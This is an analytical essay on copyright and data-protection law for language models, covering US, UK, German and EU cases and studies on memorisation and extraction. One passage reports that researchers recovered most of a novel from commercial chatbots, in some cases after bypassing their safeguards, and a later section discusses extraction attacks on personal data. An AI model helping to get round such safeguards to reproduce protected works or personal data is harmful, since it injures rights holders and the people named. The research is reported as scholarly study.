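The first federal appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training dealt with a much simpler system. The start-up ROSS Intelligence had built a search engine for lawyers. A user typed a legal question in plain language, and the system returned relevant passages from about ten million judicial opinions, which are free of copyright.

To train its software, ROSS had contractors write some 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages labelled from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractors based many of the questions on headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service. A headnote is an editor's short statement of a point of law in a case. The software learned from the memos which passages answer which questions. ROSS argued, among other things, that its use of the headnotes was non-expressive.

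On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against ROSS in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for three judges, called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court held that the headnotes were original enough for protection and that ROSS had used them for a highly similar purpose, to compete directly with Westlaw. ROSS had advertised its product against Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

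The description of training as extracting statistics fits ROSS's system better than it fits any chatbot. In a footnote, Montgomery-Reeves described machine learning as software that learns to recognise patterns in which outputs respond to which inputs. Users of ROSS's product saw passages written by judges, not headnotes. Showing that its software extracted patterns and kept the plaintiff's words from the public was not enough for ROSS to win, and it lost because of what it wanted the patterns for.

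The court also distinguished the system from generative AI because it created no new expression. Judge Stephanos Bibas, whose 2025 ruling the court upheld, had similarly limited his decision to non-generative AI, according to Jenner & Block's *Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*. *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) lists two more differences between this case and the lawsuits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI: the headnotes were not very creative, and ROSS's product competed more directly with the source it had copied.

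Lawyers disagree about how much these differences will protect chatbot developers. A developer can argue that a system which writes new text is more transformative than a search engine. A publisher can answer that if ROSS's use was unfair even though its product displayed none of Thomson Reuters's material, a chatbot that answers readers' questions about the news has a weaker defense. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), written for the rights holders' group Copyright Alliance, took the publishers' side. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called the ruling a disservice to fair use. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, copyright lawyers expected litigants to test the ruling's reasoning almost immediately.

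### The New York litigation

The most important test is under way in Manhattan. The Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, sued OpenAI in September 2023, and the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. In April 2025 a dozen similar cases went to Judge Sidney Stein to be handled together. The authors' cases concern 212 books and seven older models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini.

In the background to an April 2025 ruling on motions to dismiss, Stein wrote that a language model's output results from its prediction of "the most likely string of text" to follow the user's text. This is slightly wrong as an account of decoding. The software normally draws tokens partly at random, and even always taking the most probable token would not guarantee the most probable string. Suppose that "A" has a probability of 0.6 as the next word and "B" 0.4, but the best continuation after "A" has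 a probability of only 0.3, against 0.9 after "B". Software that always took the most probable token would choose "A" and produce a string of probability 0.18, although one of probability 0.36 was available. Stein's description also omits post-training. The error did not affect the ruling, because Stein drew no conclusion about fair use from it.

In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide the main questions by summary judgment, without a trial. The Authors Guild and its co-plaintiffs want a ruling that OpenAI and Microsoft infringed copyright by pirating books, copying them for training and trading them with each other, and that fair use does not excuse this.

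#### OpenAI's two descriptions

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in the authors' cases, contains the most complete version of the statistical argument. OpenAI argues that the purpose of pretraining was to derive "broad, unprotectable statistical patterns" of language, whereas authors write books for people to enjoy. On the second fair use factor, OpenAI concedes for this motion that the books contain creative expression but denies that it copied them for that expression. It cites the passage on word frequencies from *Google Books* in support.

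As evidence of its purpose, OpenAI points out that it judges pretraining mainly by the loss on texts the model has never seen. A low loss on those texts shows that the model has learned something general, but a model can generalise well and still memorise particular passages. OpenAI comes close to admitting this elsewhere in the brief, where it writes that nothing in pretraining lets a model distinguish patterns that belong to the language from patterns that exist because a particular copyrighted work is popular. It relies on other measures, such as removing duplicates, later training and output filters, to keep memorised passages from users.

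In the same brief, OpenAI also makes a larger claim for the technology, calling next-word prediction "a simple way to model intelligence". It argues that if a model can read a long judicial analysis and supply the sentence that grants or denies the motion, this suggests the model has internalised reading comprehension and basic legal reasoning.

The companion brief for the news cases, OpenAI's second *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the same day, first describes the models as reading. According to the brief, they have "read about" the Giants' 1951 baseball title and can recount it in whatever style a user likes. Statistical patterns appear only later, alongside "facts about the world". The description suits the plaintiffs in each case. Because a novelist's facts are invented, OpenAI says that it took patterns from novels. In the news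 cases it can present the model as a well-read person, since newspapers publish real facts, which nobody owns.

These descriptions are compatible, because accurate prediction can require knowledge and skill. But a judge who accepts that a model reads and reasons has less cause to accept that training used none of a work's expression, since a person who reads a novel takes in its expression.

#### The government's statement of interest

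Three days before these briefs, the federal government, which is not a party, gave Stein its view in a filing that does not bind the court. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) argues that training on copyrighted text is fair use, and that a contrary ruling would hold back American AI developers and favour the largest companies, because they might be the only ones able to afford licences.

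The department quotes Stein's sentence about the most likely string and the Times's own complaint, which also describes models as predicting likely words. From these it concludes that OpenAI uses articles to learn "statistical patterns in written text, including vocabulary, syntax, and knowledge", not to duplicate their expression. Vocabulary and syntax are patterns in the ordinary sense, but a system that has acquired knowledge from a newspaper has acquired much of what subscribers pay for. The legal point survives because facts are free for anyone to use, and calling the patterns "statistical" adds nothing to it.

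Elsewhere in the statement, the department describes the model quite differently. It speaks of building "an intelligent, interactive model" and credits language models with helping researchers to major breakthroughs, citing an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry and Anthropic's work on protein design. It also compares training to the young Joan Didion typing out Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked. It argues that if training and output were a single use, Didion would have owed Hemingway money for everything she published. The example supports the department's point about learning, but it does not answer Chhabria's concern that a model can produce books on a scale no single writer could match.

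The statement's central legal claim is that a court must judge each use separately. The department bases this on a 2023 Supreme Court decision, *Warhol*, and on *Google Books*, in which the Second Circuit examined the search function, the snippets and the copies for libraries one by one. It concedes that some outputs may not be transformative, if a model reconstructs an original work and distributes it, but it would leave those for separate claims. It argues that training reveals nothing to the public, and that later outputs that might harm the market are irrelevant to judging the training.

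The department therefore calls Chhabria's theory of dilution deeply flawed, arguing that outputs cannot do the kind of harm that copyright law recognises unless they are substantially similar to a protected work. In a footnote, it says the Copyright Office's endorsement of a similar theory deserves no deference. It does not answer the Office's objection to calling training non-expressive. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, in a note to clients titled *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*, reads the filing as proposing a practical rule that separates internal training from public outputs.

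#### The October briefs

The news publishers answered OpenAI and Microsoft on 23 October 2026 in a 76-page brief, which PayAuthors summarises in *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). The publishers argue that OpenAI copied articles to deliver news to readers, the same purpose the articles already had. They also say the defendants' own experts admit that the models did not need news content to generalise.

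This second argument uses the statistical description against the defendants. A parodist has to copy from the song being mocked, but a developer who wants only the general patterns of English could find them in other texts, and so has a weaker justification for taking these. OpenAI's best reply, which it made to Stein, is that a useful model needs hundreds of billions of words or more from many kinds of sources. Alsup had reasoned in *Bartz* that if training needs so many works, using any one of them is about as reasonable as using the next. The need for so many words is a reason to use a great deal of text, but not a reason to use these texts without paying.

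On 6 November Stein approved 56 amicus briefs, which are submissions by people and organisations that are not parties to the case. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the filers. The News/Media Alliance, the Association of American Publishers, the screenwriters' guilds and the economist Joseph Stiglitz supported the plaintiffs. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the American Library Association, Authors Alliance and several technology trade groups supported OpenAI and Microsoft.

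The defendants' supporters also use the statistical description. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the Computer and Communications Industry Association, which told Stein that developers analyse works and do not copy them for consumption or distribution. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and supported neither party, considered the training of ChatGPT's models probably fair, but not ChatGPT's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in its answers. The text of a fetched page is part of the model's input as it writes, and a description of pretraining does not cover what happens to that text.

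Sag, the scholar who did most to develop the idea of non-expressive use, also filed in support of neither party, although OpenAI included his filing in a published selection of twenty that back fair use. He regards training as highly transformative and rejects what he calls vague assertions that models "absorb" expressive value. He would judge how transformative the use is by the outputs a model produces under realistic conditions.

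### What carries the argument

Without the statistical description, the department's case would be that training copies reach no reader, that plaintiffs can sue over individual outputs, and that competition from dissimilar works is not a harm the law recognises. These arguments hold equally well if the model is described as a reader, a compressed archive or an artificial mind. Alsup reached the same result by comparing the model to a reader instead of describing it in statistical terms.

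The argument depends far more on separating training from output than on describing training as the extraction of patterns. A judge who accepted the description but not the separation would have to ask how the model's output affects the market for books and news, and the description does not help answer that question. ROSS could describe its training in the same way, and it lost.

It is less firm than it looks, however, because the people who rely on it divide the process in different places.

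| | Obtaining books and training on them | Training and output |
|---|---|---|
| Alsup in *Bartz* | Separate, where Anthropic kept pirated copies in a library | Separate; the authors challenged only the training |
| Chhabria in *Kadrey* | Judged together | Judged together for harm to the market |
| OpenAI | One use with one purpose | Separate, if an output is said to infringe |
| US Department of Justice | May raise distinct questions; discusses only training | Separate |
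| Sag | Not distinct uses, but the source may matter to market harm | Outputs show how transformative the use is |

OpenAI wants Stein to judge the downloading of pirated books by its ultimate purpose, building a useful model. It cites *Google Books* because the Second Circuit did not examine the scanning in isolation. The department cites the same decision to argue that uses should be considered separately. Both readings are defensible, since the Second Circuit judged the scans by the services they made possible and then considered those services one at a time. But the court treated what each service gave the public as part of the use. Training gives the public nothing until the model produces output, so a judge who asks about the purpose of training will soon be asking about output too.

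The department refuses to count competition from a model's output as a harm of training, yet it counts better journalism, new art and help for national security officials as benefits of training, although these also come from the model's output. It has a legal basis for treating them differently. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court told judges to consider the public benefits that copying is likely to produce, while copyright law has traditionally recognised harm only from substitutes for protected expression. This defence depends on which harms count, and it would work even if training and output were one continuous use.

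If Stein adopts that rule, the authors' evidence about competing books becomes largely irrelevant. If he follows Chhabria, he will need to know how many such books there are, who buys them and what those readers would have bought otherwise. As of mid-November 2026 he had not ruled.

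## Copyright: whether a trained model contains copies of works

Separating training from output leaves open how to treat the trained model itself. If its weights contain a novel, the developer keeps a copy for as long as it keeps the model, and anyone who downloads the weights makes another. If the weights contain only patterns, a developer who deletes the training texts has no copy left.

Developers often reply, accurately, that a model stores probabilities and no text. But a set of probabilities can be enough to reproduce a text, so this does not settle whether the model contains copies.

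### Memorisation, extraction and verbatim output

A model has memorised a text if its weights encode the text well enough for the model to reproduce it closely. Extraction means getting the model to output the memorised text, usually as a deliberate test. Output is verbatim if it matches the original word for word over some minimum length, which researchers and litigants set differently.

Suppose a tester gives a model the beginning of a passage from a book. The chance that the model will produce the next 50 tokens, or about 37 words, exactly as printed is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each correct token in turn.

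| Probability of each correct token | Chance that all 50 come out exactly | Average number of attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 60.5% | Fewer than 2 |
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 13 |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | About 190 |
| 0.5 | Less than one in a quadrillion | More than a quadrillion |

"It only outputs probabilities" is true in every row, but the model produces the passage more than half the time in the first row and almost never in the last.

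The table assumes that the software draws each token at random in proportion to the probabilities. If the software always picks the most probable token, it reproduces even a passage from the last row every time, as long as each correct token is more probable than any other token. The developer's choice of decoding method can therefore determine whether users ever see a passage that the weights encode.

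Information theory can be used to measure how much of a passage a model supplies. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, can use a model's predictions to store a passage in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gives to the whole passage. A 50-token passage takes about 0.7 bits if each token has a probability of 0.99, and 50 bits if each has a probability of 0.5. Someone with the model and the prompt would need these extra bits to recover the passage with certainty. A low number alone does not prove memorisation, since continuing "1, 2, 3, 4" also takes almost no extra bits, but it is good evidence when nobody could have guessed the passage.

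### How much of a book researchers can recover

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured how well 14 models whose weights anyone can download had memorised 200 books. In more than 3,000 experiments, they gave a model a short excerpt from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with the exact words that follow. With open weights, testers can read the probabilities directly instead of generating text thousands of times to see how often those words appear.

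Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, either in whole or in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024, had memorised some books entirely, including *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Given only the novel's first few words and generating text without random sampling, the model produced almost the whole book nearly verbatim.

The first version of the paper, from May 2025, reported about 42% for the same model and novel. This was the share of the book covered by 50-token passages that the model had at least an even chance of reproducing exactly, which requires an average probability of about 0.986 per token. The two results are compatible because a passage can have less than an even chance under random sampling and still be reproduced when the software makes no random draws. A lawyer who cites a percentage therefore needs to state which test produced it.

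Cooper and colleagues criticise both sides in the copyright lawsuits for sweeping claims about memorisation, and their results support that criticism. The Harry Potter result contradicts any developer's claim that language models hold no books, but a novelist cannot infer from it that the same model holds a less famous novel.

Commercial products are harder to test, because developers usually withhold the weights and put filters around the model. In January 2026 Ahmed, Cooper and two colleagues reported tests of four such products, scored by counting only long, nearly verbatim stretches of a book. By that measure, they recovered 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 without bypassing any safeguards. After bypassing the safeguards on the other two, they recovered 95.8% from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1,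 which eventually refused to continue.

The set-up differed between products, so these percentages can't be used to rank the models by how much they memorised. GPT-4.1's low score may be due as much to its refusals as to what its weights contain. All four products are now old, but the results show that the finding about open models extends to products that millions of people used.

### Getty Images v. Stability AI

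Two European courts ruled a week apart in November 2025 on whether a model contains works from its training data. They reached opposite results.

The English case concerned Stable Diffusion, an image generator that does not predict tokens. During training, software adds random noise to existing pictures and the model learns to estimate that noise. To generate a picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. The case is relevant to language models because the developer, Stability AI, relied on a similar description of the weights as a record of learned patterns.

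The photo agency Getty Images dropped its claim against Stability AI about training for lack of a connection to the UK, according to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*, and its claim about outputs after Stability blocked the prompts in question. The remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement, which means dealing in infringing copies, as an importer of pirated DVDs does. Getty argued, as Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, that making the model's weights would have infringed its copyright if Stability had done it in the UK, and that the imported model was therefore an infringing copy.

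On this theory, Getty did not have to show that the weights contained any photographs. William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that Getty did not say its works were stored in the model.

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an "article" in the statute can be intangible. However, she held that an infringing copy has to be or contain a copy, as Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims* explains. By analogy, someone who photocopies a protected manual to build a clock may infringe copyright, but the finished clock is not a copy of the manual.

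The judge then applied this to the weights. She found that training on the photographs alters the weights but that the finished model stores none of the photographs (paragraph 600 of the judgment, quoted in Wiggin, 2025). She called the weights "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

That sentence is weak authority on memorisation, although lawyers for AI developers can cite it. Getty had not contended that the model stored its photographs, so the judge had no dispute about extraction to resolve. The fact that weights result from learned patterns also does not prove that they hold no copy, since a model can learn a whole text as a pattern. Her interpretation of the statute is more robust, because if an infringing copy must be a copy, Getty's theory fails however the weights work.

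The Court of Appeal heard Getty's appeal in November 2026. The appeal will leave important questions open in the UK because Getty had dropped its claims about training and outputs. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* discussed this limit before the hearing.

### GEMA v. OpenAI

The Munich case depended on what the model could reproduce. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and composers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs. They include "Atemlos", made famous by Helene Fischer, and Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer", according to Heuking's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* (2025). Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that GEMA alleged the chatbot gave large parts of the lyrics verbatim in response to simple queries.

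OpenAI answered that its models do not store particular training texts and that the weights only reflect what the models learned from the training data as a whole. It also argued that users were responsible for the outputs, because their prompts produced them.

The court compared the outputs with the lyrics and concluded that the songs were too long and complex to have appeared by coincidence. datenrecht.ch's *LG München Vervielfältigung bei einer reproduzierbaren Memorisierung in einem LLM* quotes its finding that the texts are in the model. Their presence there was enough to count as a reproduction under German copyright law, which follows a 2001 EU directive covering copies made "by any means and in any form", including partial and temporary ones. Given this wording, the court considered it irrelevant that the weights hold the lyrics only as probability values. It did not have to establish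 how a model memorises a song or which weights are involved.

The court largely accepted OpenAI's description of the mechanism but rejected the inference that the model contains no copies. A music file on a phone also consists of numbers that mean nothing to a listener until software decodes them.

OpenAI's description could have helped the company more under the EU's exception for text and data mining. A 2019 directive permits copying for this purpose unless the rights holder opts out, and defines text and data mining as automated analysis that generates information such as "patterns, trends and correlations". Developers describe training in similar terms in the American fair use cases. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) interprets the judgment as confirming that the exception covers training, as long as it does not lead to memorisation.

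PwC's *LG München* gives the court's reasons for that limit. The court reasoned that mining extracts only information, so it does not endanger authors' income. A copy that remains in the model does endanger that income, and the exception provides no payment for the copy. The court also considered memorisation a risk that came entirely from OpenAI's side, and extending the exception to memorised lyrics would have made songwriters bear it.

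GEMA won an injunction, damages, and the right to information about how the lyrics were used. It lost its claim that ChatGPT had violated songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the injunction bars OpenAI from reproducing the lyrics or storing them on infrastructure in Germany, and an appeal is pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

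The same chamber has since applied its reasoning to music. In GEMA's case against Suno, an American company whose AI generates songs, the chamber found that the model had memorised six compositions, Conventus Law reports. The chamber also applied US copyright law to the training in the United States and rejected fair use.

### Why the two courts disagreed

| | *Getty v. Stability AI* | *GEMA v. OpenAI* |
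|---|---|---|
| System | Stable Diffusion, an image model | ChatGPT 4 and 4o, language models |
| Legal question | Was the imported model an "infringing copy"? | Did the model contain a reproduction "in any form"? |
| Evidence of storage | Getty did not contend that the model stored its works | Long stretches of the lyrics in answers to simple queries |
| Inference from the mechanism | Weights are learned patterns and store no copy | Storage as probabilities makes no difference |

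The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The English judge did not rule out that a model could contain a copy, but Getty had given her no reason to find that this one did. The Munich court's order concerns nine songs whose lyrics people could retrieve from the model, and the court did not hold that every trained model contains its training texts. On the Munich evidence, an English judge could find that a language model stores the lyrics while applying the same definition of an infringing copy as in Getty's case.

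Smith and the Munich court disagree about what follows from the description of the mechanism. Smith inferred from "learned patterns" that there was no copy, whereas the Munich court rejected that inference. The extraction studies favour the Munich court, since Llama's weights are also the product of learned patterns and a reader can extract a whole novel from them.

### Is memorisation only incidental?

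Critics of the Munich ruling argue that memorisation is a by-product of learning a language and should not count as copying. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post, accepts that models can memorise training texts verbatim, especially if the model is large or the texts appear many times. But no single weight corresponds to a work, because a memorised text depends on interactions among many weights that the model also uses for language in general.

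The post also cites an estimate by Morris and colleagues that language models store about 3.6 bits per weight. For a model with a billion weights, that is about 450 megabytes, compared with hundreds of gigabytes or more of training text.

By this estimate, such a model cannot have memorised everything, but it could still have memorised some works. The plain text of a short novel takes up about half a megabyte, so 450 megabytes would have room for 900 novels. The lyrics in the Munich case would fill a few kilobytes. A model's average capacity does not show whether it has memorised a particular song, but this can be tested directly.

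Some scholars support the point about single weights. Okoń reports in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law* that most German and international scholars consider memorisation a reproduction, while a minority, Leistner and Antoine, disagree because nobody can identify specific works within the weights. Their objection seems too strict, because an encrypted file still contains a book even though nobody can pick out a chapter without the key.

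A model does differ from an encrypted file when a court has to choose a remedy. Deleting the file removes one book and harms nothing else. The weights that encode a song also help the model write emails, so a court that orders them destroyed removes a whole product because of a few pages of lyrics. That is a good reason to choose a remedy carefully, but it does not affect whether a copy exists.

German law allows a work to be used incidentally as an insignificant accessory to a main work, such as a painting in the background of a film scene. According to PwC, the Munich court found no main work to which the lyrics could be an accessory. EU law also exempts some transient or incidental copies, but only temporary ones, and a model's weights can last for years. The directive's definition of reproduction does not depend on the developer's intention.

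The objection is stronger when a model reproduces a work only in fragments, or only when prompted with a long passage from it. A tester who supplies half of a poem has supplied much of the information needed to guess the rest. The Munich queries were simple, so the lyrics had to come from the weights unless the chatbot had looked them up.

### Like Company v. Google

The first case about generative AI to reach the Court of Justice of the European Union began with a Hungarian news article. Like Company, which runs several web portals, reported in July 2023 that the singer Kozsó wanted to introduce freshwater dolphins into an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user later asked Google's chatbot to summarize the article. Like Company sued Google in Budapest under the EU right that protects press publishers against online reuse of their publications.

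In questions published by IE-Forum, the Hungarian court asked the EU court, among other things, whether it matters that the chatbot "merely predicts the next word on the basis of observed patterns". Courts seldom ask so directly whether this description has legal consequences.

At the hearing, Google's lawyer Albrecht Conrad argued that a system that builds text from probabilities may produce a text that already exists elsewhere, and that statistically nobody can rule this out, Courthouse News reported. This argument works for short or conventional phrases, since two reporters can write the same sentence about the weather, but not for long and distinctive passages, which random draws practically never produce by coincidence. A model that regularly produces such a passage must have it in its weights or in its input.

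In this case, the text more likely came from the model's input than from its weights. Google's chatbot uses retrieval-augmented generation, which adds fetched web pages to the model's input, so the model can repeat an article that its weights do not contain. In Lin's terms, such a page is in contextual memory, while the lyrics in the Munich case were in parametric memory.

In an opinion delivered on 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, recommended that it treat the two questions about training as inadmissible. Nothing showed that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles, and he did not regard training as an "online use" of a press publication. For completeness, he added that the exception for text and data mining generally permits training. He warned that some of his views on the hypothetical questions were only provisional (Szpunar, 2026,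 *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*).

The Advocate General proposed a two-factor test for the chatbot's answers, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). The first factor is whether the chatbot obtained the article unlawfully, for instance by getting around a paywall. The second is whether the answer only relates facts or reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. The provider would be responsible if such reuse is inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against it.

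Neither factor depends on how the chatbot chooses its next word. A paraphrase that keeps the article's recognisable form could infringe despite sharing few phrases with the original, and a list of facts would not infringe even if the model had memorised them.

Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) reported the opinion as a loss for Google, but Like Company's own example did not appear to meet the test. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the chatbot hallucinated much of the summary, including details that were not in the article, such as the dimensions of a special pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep.

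The opinion does not bind the judges, who have begun deliberating. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Munich court had pointed to this case as one that would clarify EU law. If the judges follow Szpunar and decline to answer the training questions, they will leave open whether weights that encode a text are a copy of it. The court hearing OpenAI's appeal in Munich could then refer that question to the Court of Justice.

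Some scholars favour the view that a trained model does not contain copies of works. Guadamuz (2026), in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright*, criticised Szpunar's questions at the hearing and argued that statistical patterns in the weights are not copies. This is probably right for most texts in a training collection, but the Munich evidence concerned the exceptions, which a general argument about patterns does not address.

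### Extraction tests and ordinary use

In the New York litigation, OpenAI relied on its expert's finding of 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, or about one in 833,000. This seems to conflict with researchers' recovery of most of a novel from a model.

A sample of chats shows what a model outputs in ordinary use, so it can miss text that an extraction test would find. Few people ask a chatbot for the text of a novel, and filters may block the answer when they do. A model could therefore contain a complete novel and never output a sentence of it in 20 million conversations. The number of matches also depends on how long a match has to be and which works the expert searched for, and a search for verbatim text misses close paraphrases.

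A court needs extraction tests to decide whether a model's weights contain a copy of a work. The US Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, with or without a machine. Under both this definition and the European one, a single stored copy counts even if nobody uses it, as with a pirated film on a hard drive that nobody has watched.

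How often a model reproduces a work matters more for harm. A novelist who claims that readers use ChatGPT instead of buying the book has to show that readers can easily get the book from it and that a significant number do. One verbatim output in 833,000 chats favours OpenAI here, and a test in which researchers worked for hours to obtain a chapter has limited relevance. *Google Books* is a precedent because the plaintiffs reconstructed part of a book from snippets and this did not defeat fair use. Extraction tests are still somewhat relevant to harm, because they show what users could obtain if the developer removed its filters or a simple method became widely known.

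Even at a rate as low as one in 833,000, a service that handled a billion chats a day would produce about 1,200 verbatim outputs a day. Each could be the subject of a separate claim, whatever the court decides about training.

The choice of evidence also affects the remedy. A developer can filter infringing output, and better filters could bring the 24 down to zero without changing the weights. If the weights themselves contain a copy, filters do not remove it, and the developer has to license the work, retrain the model or take it off the market. Developers who publish their weights have a further difficulty, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without filters and test which books it contains.

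## Data protection: whether a model contains personal data

Models can memorise facts about people, and in the European Union those people have rights over the facts. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information about an identified or identifiable person. This includes a name with a birthday, or a customer number that someone can trace to the customer. Information is anonymous, and outside the regulation, only if nobody can link it to a person by means they are reasonably likely to use. Personal data is still personal data after publication, as *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) points out, so the GDPR covers much of the web text that developers train on.

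If a model's weights contain personal data, any company that stores the model is processing that data and needs a legal basis to do so. People can ask the company what it holds about them, have errors corrected and, under certain conditions, have the data erased. A regulator might also stop the company from using a model whose developer had no right to the training data. If the weights contain no personal data, these duties apply only to the training and to the finished product's inputs and outputs. A company that runs somebody else's model could then ignore how the developer trained it.

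### The Hamburg thesis

In *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information argued that language models store no personal data. The commissioner's example is the German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied"), which a typical tokenizer splits into "M", "ia", "Mü", "ller", "hat", "gel", "ogen" and a full stop. A model holds these fragments and learned relations between them, but it has no entry for Mia Müller. In some contexts, for example, "Mü" is more likely to be followed by "ller" than by "he" (as in "Mühe", "effort"). According to the commissioner, training turns texts into such relations and loses the references to particular people, so a model generates all its output anew rather than retrieving it from a record.

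The commissioner then compares the fragments with things that the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Each of these points to a particular person or to something that belongs to one, whereas "Mü" and "ller" do not, and how often they occur together is a fact about the German language. In the commissioner's view, the weights lack any link to a person, so it does not matter what means someone might use to identify anybody.

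By this argument, a filing cabinet would contain no personal data either. A card that reads "Mia Müller has lied" consists of letters that individually relate to no one, but their arrangement conveys information about her. In a model the arrangement depends on context, and the commissioner's qualification, "in certain contexts", covers the cases that matter. If a model gives "Mia Müller" a high probability after "The treasurer who stole from the Lübeck rowing club is", its weights encode an allegation about a woman. Counting which fragments tend to follow which is a better description of old trigram models than of current ones.

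The commissioner also rejects a comparison with encryption, because a key restores an encrypted text completely, whereas nothing can restore the full training data from a model. That is true, but a person whose data can be recovered from a model has the same rights whether or not everyone else's data can be recovered too.

Denmark's data protection authority had also concluded, in October 2023, that a model does not itself contain personal data, comparing it to a statistical report that contains only aggregated results. But aggregated results can still reveal personal data. For example, a table of average incomes by village and occupation reveals a dentist's income if the village has only one dentist.

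#### Extraction attacks

Researchers had already made models reproduce training data when the Hamburg paper appeared, but the commissioner doubted that this proved storage in the legal sense. A model can produce a true statement by coincidence, and reproduction typically takes a deliberate attack. Under the Court of Justice's case law, a means of identification counts only if it is lawful and does not require disproportionate time, cost and labour. An attack that overcomes technical protections may be a crime in Germany. Attackers also need expertise, and they cannot tell extracted text from hallucinated text without the training data, which developers rarely publish in full. One research team had reported costs of only $200, but the commissioner objected that this covered 25 million queries and not the team's skill, its time or the nine terabytes of text with which it compared the results.

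Unlike the argument about tokens, these claims concern what people can get out of a model, so evidence can contradict them. Some now look weak. Researchers have since recovered most of a novel from commercial chatbots, in two cases without bypassing any safeguards. *Language models with and without personal data*, by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, gives a simpler example in which a user asks ChatGPT or Copilot who heads the Swiss data protection authority, and so obtains a statement about a person without giving the name. The question is not an attack, and the official can check the answer without consulting nine terabytes of text.

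Such an answer shows that the weights hold the name, provided the chatbot did not look it up. It does not show whether the weights hold data about less prominent people, since a model can contain personal data about a head of government and none about her neighbour. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, gave three wrong answers about Kalai's birthday, which suggests that it had not stored the right date.

#### The consequences for people's rights

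The Hamburg Commissioner's paper concludes that someone whom a company's chatbot describes wrongly can demand access, correction and possibly erasure for the chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not for the model. It also concludes that the GDPR's principle of accuracy does not apply to the model. In the paper's view, a developer that trains on personal data without a legal basis breaks the law, but another company may still use the resulting model. The paper advises companies to install filters against extraction, although it doubts that anything extracted would count as personal data.

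### The European Data Protection Board's test

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of the national authorities, took a different view five months later. In response to a question from Ireland's authority, the EDPB concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that a finished model trained on personal data does not always fall outside the definition of personal data, and that authorities have to examine each model.

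The Board describes how a model works much as Hamburg does. It accepts that a model usually contains no separate records, only parameters that represent probabilistic relationships. But it holds that personal data may remain "absorbed" in those parameters, and that information can relate to a person regardless of how it is encoded. The Munich court reasoned similarly about song lyrics in *GEMA v. OpenAI*.

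Under the Board's test, a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data directly from it and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries are both insignificant for every person whose data was used in training. The test covers data obtained through queries "intentionally or not", so accidental disclosures count as well as attacks. Authorities should consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. A model on a company's internal server might therefore pass, although the same model would fail if the company published its weights. A model tuned to imitate one person's voice cannot pass, because its purpose is to supply that person's data.

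If personal data remains in the model, authorities decide case by case whether unlawful training affects the lawfulness of later use. The earlier violation counts against a developer that relies on its "legitimate interest" in running the model, and a company that deploys another developer's model should have checked where the data came from. If the developer has made the model anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the earlier violation does not affect that use. Hamburg's conclusion about unlawful training therefore holds only for models that pass the anonymity test. Authorities can also impose fines, or order the deletion of the training data or even of the model.

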